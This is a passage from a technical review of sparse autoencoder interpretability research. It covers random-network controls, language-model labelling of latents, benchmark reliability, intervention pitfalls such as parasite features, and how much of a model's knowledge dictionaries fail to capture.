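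Shi and colleagues report that a random network scored higher than a trained one on targeted probe perturbation, a test that removes the latents most important to one probe and checks whether other probes are unaffected. The researchers who found this cautioned that the score is relative to each model's own probes, and that the random model's probes were much less accurate to begin with.

### Artificial data with known features

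Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

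Good reconstruction again did not mean that the learned directions were correct, but the task was hard. Ignoring constants, the earlier estimate for sparse optimisation, k log(M/k), implies that reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 101 dimensions, and the data had 100. On the easier data described earlier, with 50 perpendicular features, an SAE with the right L0 recovered all of them. TopK's success also did not extend to Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one.

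A method that fails on artificial data can't be trusted on real activations with similar structure. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a language model, whose features might be correlated, hierarchical or curved in ways the artificial data leave out.

### Why a failed control discredits the score

If a score is as high for random directions as for learned ones, it is not evidence for or against the learned directions being features.

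Suppose, for example, that a researcher using the BERT results considers a direction equally likely to be learned or random, and treats neurons as examples of learned directions. Finding a pattern multiplies the odds that the direction is learned by 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98, so the odds barely change. A researcher who compared neurons only with random sentences would have used 0.80/0.14, or about 5.7, and mistaken the pattern for good evidence.

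Trained dictionaries clearly beat controls on some tests. Dictionaries trained on networks that predict chess moves recover far more of the board than dictionaries trained on a random network. Shi and colleagues also describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who used the earlier GPT-2 task about names in sentences. They tested whether editing a few latents has the same effect as replacing the activation with one from a different prompt. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

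Both tests have a right answer that is fixed in advance, either a board position or a specified change in behaviour. In the label test, a language model proposes an answer after seeing what the latent does, so many different latents can pass. The successes show that dictionaries learn something about these networks, but they don't show that every latent with a convincing label is a feature.

### Labels written by language models

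Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to label, so researchers use language models instead. In a typical procedure, used by Korznikov and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini is given up to 15 of the examples that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short label. A second copy of the model is given the label and 100 text sequences, 50 that activate the latent and 50 chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

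A label can get a high score even if it is much too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on religious texts in Arabic script, and its label is "Arabic script". All 50 activating sequences contain Arabic script, and few of the random ones do, so the score is nearly perfect. The test doesn't include Arabic news or recipes, which would reveal the mistake.

Using equal numbers of activating and random sequences also makes a label look more precise than it is. Suppose a latent is active in one sequence in 1,000, and the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly, for a score of 0.9. Out of 100,000 ordinary sequences, the judge would select 90 of the 100 that activate the latent and 9,990 that don't. Fewer than 1% of its selections would be correct.

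If the test sequences are a random sample of ordinary text, a rare latent may not fire on any of them. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If neither appears in the sample, the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score, because predicting "inactive" is correct for every sequence.

A latent can get a low interpretability score because it is incoherent or because its written label is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore proposes tests that don't require a label.

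### Whether a latent fires when it should

The examples that activate a latent don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably latents fire on new texts similar to their examples. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples for each latent, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. They didn't give the model a label for the latent, so a bad label couldn't lower the count.

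One study tested 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blinded check of 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents, people rated 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated them. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents rather than from badly written texts.

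Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but 82 of 1,347 is only about 6%. The true share could be higher or lower, because they had to exclude nearly 80% of the latents they sampled. Some fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and others stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, which fits the finding that absorption is worse in larger dictionaries.

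A researcher can check the label itself, which this test doesn't do, by having a language model write texts from the label alone. If a latent fires on texts modelled on its examples but not on texts written from its label, the label is probably too broad. If it fires on neither, the latent misses some cases of the feature it appears to represent.

### An audit of the benchmarks

Researchers who propose a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) design usually compare it with older ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests. He ran each one five times on the same SAE to measure noise, checked whether scores rose as SAEs trained, and compared scores with the right answer on artificial data.

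He calculated that two SAEs' scores from single runs must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation across repeated runs for the difference to be reliable. The table also shows how closely each test's ranking of SAEs on artificial data agreed with a ranking by how well their directions matched the true ones.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
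| Concept detection, one latent | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Label score | 0.016 | Not testable |
| Factual editing, overall score | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |

The spurious correlation removal test starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as a dataset in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the probe's bias disappears after removing the dictionary's latents most associated with gender. At the usual setting of 10 removed latents, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better dictionaries tended to score worse.

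Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with true quality at the usual setting of 10 latents. With 500 latents the correlation was 0.60, but it was higher, at 0.71, for features that the dictionary had no room to include. With 500 latents, scores on both tests also fell as SAEs trained. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Concept detection was the most reliable of these tests, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five. But on artificial data, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between matched latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test therefore can't distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

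The tests are also poor at ranking similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. A researcher who trains each variant once could easily mistake chance variation for a better design.

The label and editing tests need real text, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features. Label scores have little noise, and the gap of 0.02 to 0.03 between trained and soft-frozen SAEs would be reliable by his standard. But Korznikov and colleagues used a different scoring procedure and ran it only once. Even if the gap is real, consistent scores don't show that the test measures whether latents are features.

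### Scoring the whole dictionary

Zhang and Wang argue that evaluations of a dictionary should start from its purpose. They want its latents to be basic units for explaining a model, ideally with one latent per concept. From this they derive five criteria: each latent stands for one concept, no two latents stand for the same concept, every concept has a latent, no latent goes unused, and only a few latents are active at once.

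They also propose a harder test of labels. A judge sees the label and three texts on which the latent's activity is low, medium and high, and must rank the texts by activity. Guessing would succeed one time in six. To compare this with older tests, they gave each of 80 artificial latents a correct description and one that swapped medium and high activity. The new test scored the correct description higher for all 80. A test based on predicting activity on a fixed scale did so for 67, and tests based only on whether the latent fires did so for at most 22.

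Most evaluations average over all latents equally, but Zhang and Wang also score the most active quarter separately. Judges ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for these latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, but the most active latents matter most to anyone reading an explanation.

One example shows why scoring latents one at a time isn't enough. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, and each would get a sensible label. But their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to an activation changes the model's predictions in nearly the same way, so they may be two halves of one unit.

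The proposal still depends on a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail, and nobody has such a list for a language model. The ranking test also needs the same controls as the older tests, because a label could predict a latent's activity well even if the latent came from a random network.

### Testing a single latent

Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary of 73,728 latents and finds one whose strongest examples all mention deadlines. Korznikov and colleagues found a latent with a very similar label in a dictionary with a frozen part, so the examples alone are weak evidence. The researcher could test the latent in six steps. The results of these steps are invented.

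1. Write down the label and its limits before testing, for example "a time by which someone must do something, but not other dates". Base it on examples of weak, medium and strong activity, and set other examples aside for testing.
2. Read 100 new activating passages from news, novels and emails, again at all levels of activity. If 90 mention a deadline in all three kinds of text, the pattern isn't specific to one collection, as it was for neuron 221.
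3. Have a language model write 40 passages about deadlines and 40 near misses, such as birthdays and train times. Suppose the latent fires on 16 of the deadlines and 2 of the near misses. Its sensitivity is then 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. If the 24 missed deadlines are all legal ones and another latent fires on them, absorption is a likely cause.
4. Repeat the whole search on dictionaries with frozen parts and on one trained on a randomised copy of the network. If just 1% of control latents did as well as the candidate, a control dictionary of the same size would contain about 737 of them. The fair comparison is therefore between the candidate and the best latent from each control. A match in the random network would suggest that the latent only tracks words such as "by Friday".
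5. Train the dictionary again from other random starts and look for a latent with a similar direction that fires on the same passages. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can score well after much less training data than they need to learn reproducible latents. If no match appears, the researcher should try more data before rejecting the candidate.
6. Test whether changing the latent affects how the model handles deadlines, since none of the earlier steps shows that the model uses it.

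If the candidate latent clearly beats the controls and reappears after retraining, the researcher has good evidence that the network learned to represent some kinds of deadline. With a sensitivity of 40%, though, the latent would miss most deadlines, and "deadlines" would be the wrong label until the researcher found out which ones it misses.

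## Whether the network uses the features that are found

A latent can outperform every control, reappear after retraining and fire on the right texts without affecting anything the network does. A property may be readable from an activation only because it correlates with something the network uses, or because an earlier layer used it and no later layer removed it. Hu and colleagues cite a similar gap in the brain, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of a viewer's visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the viewer categorises the object.

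Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature's value and measuring the effect on the output, but the results can be misleading.

### A direction that no later layer reads

Suppose a layer's activation has two entries. The first is 3 if the subject of a sentence is feminine and −3 if it is masculine. The second is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The rest of the network writes "are" if the second entry is positive and "is" if it is negative. A probe can recover gender perfectly from the first entry, but changing that entry cannot affect the verb.

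Researchers use three main kinds of intervention, and each answers a different question:

- **Ablation** removes a direction, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1). Setting the first entry to zero gives (0, −1), and the network still writes "is".
- **Steering** adds a direction, to test whether it can change the behaviour. Adding (0, 2) gives (−3, 1), and the network writes "are". This doesn't show that the network ever makes such a change itself.
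- **Activation patching** copies part of the activation from a second input, to test whether that part carries the difference between the two inputs. Copying the second entry from "The men next to the counter" changes the verb. Copying the first entry from "The woman next to the counter" does not.

All three give the right answer here because each intervention changes exactly one entry. In a real network, researchers have to guess the directions.

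### How interventions mislead

One problem is that an intervention can push an activation outside its normal range. Suppose an entry a of an activation vector always lies between 9 and 11, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(5 − a). The neuron outputs 0 on every normal input, but setting a to zero makes it output 5. The intervention's effect then comes from a response that the network never normally produces.

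Replacing the entry with its value on another input avoids this mistake, but values that are normal individually can still form an unusual combination. For example, copying the direction for a city without the one for its country could produce an activation that represents Paris as being in Japan.

Overlapping directions cause a different error. In the earlier example, a network represents "French" along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0.6, 0.8). An English contract might have the activation (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the "legal text" direction. Ablating "French" leaves (0, 1.6), and the dot product with the "legal text" direction falls from 2 to 1.28. If the model handles the contract worse after the ablation, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it uses "French" for contracts. Repeating the ablation on texts without French would reveal the mistake.

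An intervention can also switch on a dormant pathway. Suppose the second entry in the verb example is −1 on every input the network ever receives, but a positive value would make the network write "are". A researcher patches the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the "woman" sentence, at (3, −1), into the "man" sentence, at (−3, −1). This gives (0, 2), so the network writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but only because the patch turned a difference in the first entry into a change in the second.

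*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over this kind of illusion. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a patch is unfaithful because it relies on a part of the activation that cannot affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a network's own features can also have such a part. For example, if a network writes "plural" along (3, 1) and later layers read only the second entry, patching along the whole direction is still faithful.

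Patching only the second entry can distinguish these two examples. It changes the verb when the network writes "plural" along (3, 1), but does nothing in the dormant case, because both inputs have the same second entry there. This test is harder to run in a real network, where many later components read the same activation in different ways.

Negative results can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain region that helps mice plan movements and exists in both hemispheres. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Someone who silenced only one side might have concluded that its activity didn't matter. Similarly, ablating a feature in a network may have little effect because the network keeps a second copy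 of it.

A latent can also be inactive where the network uses the feature. For example, the "starts with S" latent did not activate on the word "short", so removing it there would change nothing, even though the model relied on the first letter.

Hu and colleagues cite evidence that patching results can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. A component may seem important under one choice but not another, so an effect is more convincing if it appears under several.

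### Variance and influence

A standard SAE learns the directions that help most with reconstruction, which may not be the ones that later layers use. Suppose an activation has two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers read only the second. A dictionary that captures only the first would explain 99% of the variance but miss everything those layers use.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead. They replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the difference between the new and original predictions, while keeping the usual sparsity penalty. In a second version, they also penalised differences between the new and original activations at later layers. The table compares three SAEs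 for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| What the SAE must match | Latents active at once | Latents in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model's output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the others, which suggests that many of its latents describe variation with little effect on the output. The other SAEs' latents were at least as easy to interpret, but those SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

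Braun and colleagues plotted the layer 10 latents of a standard SAE and one of the second version, with similar directions close together. One region contained 593 latents from the standard SAE but only 2 from the other. The 593 had no common theme, but their directions all pointed partly away from the direction along which activations vary most.

Much of that variation comes from the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large. At all other positions, Braun and colleagues replaced the value along this direction with one from a different text. This changed the model's predictions by an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of only 0.01, which is equivalent to changing the odds between two words from 50–50 to about 57–43. Replacing the value along any of the next 29 main directions of variation had a larger effect.

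This is good evidence that a direction can have high variance but little influence, but it doesn't show that the 593 latents are useless. They are about 2% of the latents in use in that dictionary, they point only partly along this direction, and some make sense individually. The direction may also matter at the first token, where the second version of the SAE reconstructed it almost perfectly.

SAE latents can still affect a model's output more than other directions do. Braun and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues in which changes along SAE latents had a larger effect than changes along the model's main directions of variation.

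Preserving the output doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the network's own features. The SAEs trained only on the output gave much worse reconstructions at later layers, so they seem to reach similar predictions through different computations. Different training runs also produced quite different latents, though penalising reconstruction errors at later layers made the latents much more consistent. Braun and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and an even smaller model. Later designs such as transcoders also target the network's computation.

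### The objection from causal abstraction

Researchers often want to know whether the network follows a particular algorithm, as well as whether a direction has an effect. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of when a network follows a given algorithm and proposes that theory as a common language for interpretability.

For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might add the ones digits, record whether to carry a one, and then add the tens digits and any carry. For 27 + 64 there is a carry, and the answer is 91. There is no carry for 18 + 11, so if the algorithm uses that carry value when adding 27 + 64, it returns 81. A researcher looks for a part of the network's activation that corresponds to the carry, copies that part from the second problem to the first, and checks whether the network also answers 81.

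Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the match on the tested pairs of inputs but doesn't by itself show that the network implements the algorithm.

Since the carry may not occupy a single neuron, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back into an activation. The original method allows only rotations and similar linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, some map aligns any algorithm perfectly with any network that solves the same task, under a few conditions that they consider reasonable.

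Two of those conditions explain why. First, different inputs always give different activations, so an activation contains enough information to work out the value of any variable in any algorithm. Second, every possible output has an activation that produces it, so the map can turn each swapped result into an activation that gives the required answer. In effect, the map can be an enormous lookup table, so a perfect score is not evidence of how the network works.

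They also trained such maps on Pythia language models. In the task, the model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, they found near-perfect alignment even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

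One response is to allow only linear maps. These came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have partly learned the task themselves. Some features may also not be linear, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They recommend linear maps only where researchers have reason to expect linear features.

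Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and they describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their reply on this point. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map aligns the two, because the map lets a researcher control the network. But they deny that every such alignment is a good explanation. In their view, an explanation should help predict what the system will do in untested cases.

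They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map fitted only to her responses to faces gives no reason to expect this. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

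### When a linear map finds a false feature

Using only linear maps and testing them on new examples rules out lookup tables, but not every false feature. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to make a subject's gender control whether Pythia-1b writes a singular or plural verb. English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't follow one. Rotations had some effect, but adding a small linear transformation of two coordinates had a much stronger one, and it worked on sentences held out of training.

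A parasite feature combines a direction that separates two groups of inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The network doesn't normally use a dormant pathway, but it may normally use a parasite feature's steering direction. For example, it may use a direction for grammatical number to choose between singular and plural verbs.

The proof that such maps exist comes down to a scaling factor. Suppose a map turns a difference along the separating direction into a movement along the steering direction that is c times as large. Let D be the smallest difference between the two groups, and d the largest difference within a group. An activation may have to move a distance R to change the output, and it can move a distance g without changing it. The map works if swaps between groups always move the activation far enough and swaps within a group never move it too far:

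$$cD > R \quad\text{and}\quad cd < g$$

A suitable c exists whenever R/D is less than g/d. The condition is easier to meet when the groups are far apart and tightly clustered, and it doesn't require the network to connect the two directions.

The carry is a more worrying example, because researchers had seriously proposed that models use it. Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but rotations fail to align it with the carry algorithm. With the extra linear transformation, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could control the tens digit. They then moved activations to points throughout the plane that the map had found. One diagonal of the plane separated problems with a carry from those without, but moving activations along it didn't change the answer. Moving them along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by ten.

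The same test was run on a real feature in Pythia-1b, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region where it writes plural verbs, as expected if the model uses the direction.

Removing the whole plane from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 need a carry, so a model that lost this information should make far more mistakes. The model might have a second copy of the carry, so the ablation isn't conclusive. But the direction that separates carry problems can also be used to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry should not do. Together, these results make it unlikely that Llama uses this plane to carry.

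Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest that an SAE could also merge a separating direction and a steering direction into one latent, though they didn't test this. Such a latent would fire on the right inputs and steer the output, so it could pass separate tests of its label and its effect.

### What would show use

Whether a network uses a feature depends on the behaviour. Pythia-1b can choose correctly between "he" and "she", but it may not use gender to choose between "is" and "are". Researchers therefore have to name a behaviour and say what the feature does for it. For the carry in addition, they might claim that a certain direction at layer 20 causes later layers to add one to the tens digit.

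Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for whether part of a system represents something: the part must carry the information, the system must use it, and the part must be capable of being wrong. The third criterion suggests a test that doesn't require intervening on the network. If Llama answers 81 instead of 91 to 27 + 64, the direction proposed to represent the carry should sometimes show no carry. If it always shows the correct value when the model makes this kind of mistake, the model probably gets the carry from somewhere else or loses it later.

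If the network uses the carry feature, removing it should make answers exactly ten too low on problems that need a carry and leave other answers unchanged. Copying the original value back should correct the mistakes. Researchers should keep the new values within the range that normal inputs produce, and compare the results with those of equally large changes along random directions. If an ablation has no effect, they should look for other copies of the feature and remove those too.

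Researchers should also fit the same kind of map to a false algorithm, such as one in which the carry adds seven to the answer. If the false algorithm fits as well as the real one, the method is too flexible for a good fit to count as evidence. The map to the real algorithm should still work on problems written in words or with longer numbers.

The most demanding test is to trace how the feature produces its effect. A researcher would identify the later components that read the direction, change only what those components receive, and check that the answer changes as predicted. Blocking the pathway through those components should remove the effect. A parasite feature might pass the earlier tests of control but should fail this one, because the network has no pathway from the separating direction to the predicted output.

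Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks comes fairly close to this standard, because they intervened on the character count and also found the attention heads that read it. For most latents in a large dictionary, researchers have at best a label and a measured effect on the output.

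## Whether the features found cover what the model knows

Even if every latent in a dictionary matched a feature the model uses, the dictionary could leave out most of what the model knows. Enumerative safety, the plan to check every feature on a list, works only if the list is complete.

Researchers often call what a dictionary leaves out its "dark matter", but they measure it in several ways. Shi and colleagues warn against treating these measurements as interchangeable. The table lists four things a dictionary could cover.

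| What the dictionary could cover | Usual measurement | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations | Explained variance | Small directions with large effects |
| Behaviour | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Computation that the test text doesn't need |
| Computation on one prompt | Share of the influence on the output that runs through latents | Everything that other prompts would use |
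| Knowledge | Share of a list of known facts or properties that have latents | Anything not on the list |

Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a small share of the variance had most of the effect on behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues reported this experiment separately from their study of line breaks. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they estimated the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They then split the vector for a concept into a combination of 16 of these directions and a remainder.

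The first part typically held 6–7% of the variance. Replacing it with the same part of a second concept's vector put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5%. A dictionary that rebuilt only the remainder would explain over 90% of the variance in these vectors but miss most of what determines the answer. However, the experiment used models that outsiders can't inspect, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

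An explanation can match a model's behaviour without covering all of its computation. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model, of a given size, that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the predictions for the most likely next tokens. An explanation tested only on those tokens could therefore score well while leaving out most of the later layers.

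### Structure in the residual error

The residual error, a − â, is the part of an activation a that is missing from the dictionary's reconstruction â. If this error were just noise, researchers could ignore it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether a linear map can predict the error from the activation. They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

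To see why this could work, suppose an activation has two entries, (a, b), and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The reconstruction is (a, 0), so the residual error is (0, b), which is a linear function of the activation. Errors caused by a threshold are not linear in the activation. If a latent outputs zero whenever its feature's value is below 1, the error is 0.9 for a value of 0.9 but zero for a value of 2, which no linear map can produce.

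The linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and explained less for larger dictionaries. Shi and colleagues caution that these figures are averages over the activation's entries, so they aren't exact shares of the total error. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the maps did more than correct this shrinkage. A map that only lengthened the reconstructions would predict errors parallel to the activation, whereas the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it.

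The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Engels and colleagues would expect this if the error were mostly missing features in nearly perpendicular directions. A missing feature with a typical value of 2 would then add about 4 to the squared length whenever it is present, and a linear readout can sum these contributions.

Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying each token's error in a small dictionary by a single constant predicted its error in a larger one well. If larger dictionaries mainly added missing features, some tokens should have improved a lot and others hardly at all, and a single constant would have fitted poorly. Engels and colleagues suggest that once a dictionary has 16,000 latents, most of its error comes from sources that don't shrink as dictionaries grow.

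In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. In some other layers it fell somewhat. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted formula for the share of variance that a dictionary with N latents leaves unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

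The first term is a floor of about 19% that a larger dictionary never removes, if the formula continues to hold.

| Latents | Unexplained variance according to the formula | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | |
| 131,072 | 25% | 6 points |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 3 points |
| 1 billion | 19% | 3 points |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary that the researchers tested. The floor also applies only to SAEs with about 60 active latents, and the error that a linear map can't predict is smaller when more latents are active.

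### What the error might contain

Rare features that the dictionary has not learned could explain the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow. They are a less natural explanation for the part that does not shrink, because a large enough dictionary should eventually learn them.

Dense structure is a better candidate for explaining the floor. If part of the activation varies on almost every input and in many directions, a sparse dictionary would need many active latents to rebuild it, so training leaves it out. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues found a similar floor and also trained SAEs on random Gaussian data, which contain no sparse features. Going by the fitted exponents, making the dictionary 1,000 times as large would reduce the error by about a quarter on the random data, compared with about five sixths on GPT-2 small. The error from an unstructured part of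 the activation would therefore fall so slowly that it would look much like a floor.

Curved features could also add to the error, but the error on a circle shrinks quickly as local latents are added, so curvature alone doesn't imply that some error would remain however many latents are used.

The SAE could also be fitting the activations badly. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary but replaced the encoder with a stronger search for the best latent values. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the part that a linear map can't predict almost unchanged. So a weak encoder isn't the main cause, but the dictionary's directions could still be wrong.

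They suspect that the linearly predictable part of the error contains most of the missing features. New SAEs trained on this part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the unpredictable part, and their latents were easier to label, but both differences are small. Both parts increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

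The estimates of how much of the error is dense structure and how much the SAE introduces depend on a model of activations that may be wrong. The method worked on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, where its estimates correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise the researchers added. It failed on sums of random directions, and real activations could differ from both.

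### Rare features

Suppose a model has ten million features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common feature occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The N most common of M features then account for this share of all occurrences:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} 1/i} \approx \frac{\ln N + 0.58}{\ln M + 0.58}$$

A dictionary that contained exactly the 100,000 most common features would have 1% of the features but cover 12.1/16.7, or about 72%, of the occurrences. If 50 features are active on a typical token, about 14 would have no latent. Each tenfold increase in dictionary size adds about 14 percentage points, so a million latents would cover 86% of occurrences.

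Explained variance and loss are averages over text, so common features dominate both, and a dictionary can score fairly well on them while missing 99% of the features. The recovery guarantee of Peng and colleagues applies only to a feature that is about as common as all the features beyond the dictionary's size combined. In this case, the most common feature accounts for 6% of all occurrences and the missing features together account for 28%, so, ignoring the constant in the theorem, the guarantee applies to none of the features.

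However, rare features alone don't explain the measurements on Gemma. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law and features are similar in strength, each eightfold increase in dictionary size should remove about the same amount of error. Under the fitted formula, error falls by 6 points for the first eightfold increase in the table and by only 3 for the second.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appears in text. To test for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had the model describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. Chemical elements that are mentioned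 often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of latents in use. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion latents in use to be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million.

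A rare concept could lack a latent because the SAE saw too few examples of it or because Sonnet never learned it as a feature. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's. Researchers could find out by training an SAE on text that mentions rare concepts much more often. If latents for those concepts then appeared, Sonnet must already have represented them.

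Sonnet could list every borough of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their check may have missed some, because it considered only five latents per prompt and relied on written descriptions. Sonnet may also represent some boroughs with combinations of broader features. Either way, someone who read only the list of labels would not have learned that Sonnet knows the other boroughs.

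### Chess and Othello

Board games have properties that researchers can list and check exactly. A transformer trained to predict moves from written game records can learn where the pieces are without seeing a board. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested how much of this information dictionaries recover in chess and Othello.

The first score, coverage, measures how well a single latent detects each property, such as a white knight on a particular square. The second, board reconstruction, allows several latents per property. It selects all the latents that correctly indicated a property at least 95% of the time in one set of games, then predicts that property in new games whenever any of them fires.

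| Method, chess | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries for a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes show that nearly all of the board is linearly readable from the network's activations. The dictionaries may capture more than half of it despite a coverage of 0.48, because two latents can together detect what neither detects reliably alone. Suppose one latent detects the knight in openings and another detects it later in the game, and each finds half of the cases without false alarms. Each has an F1 score of only 0.67, but together they find every case. The difference between 0.85 and 0.98 is probably a better estimate of the missing information, although Karvonen and colleagues warn that it depends on the rule for combining latents.

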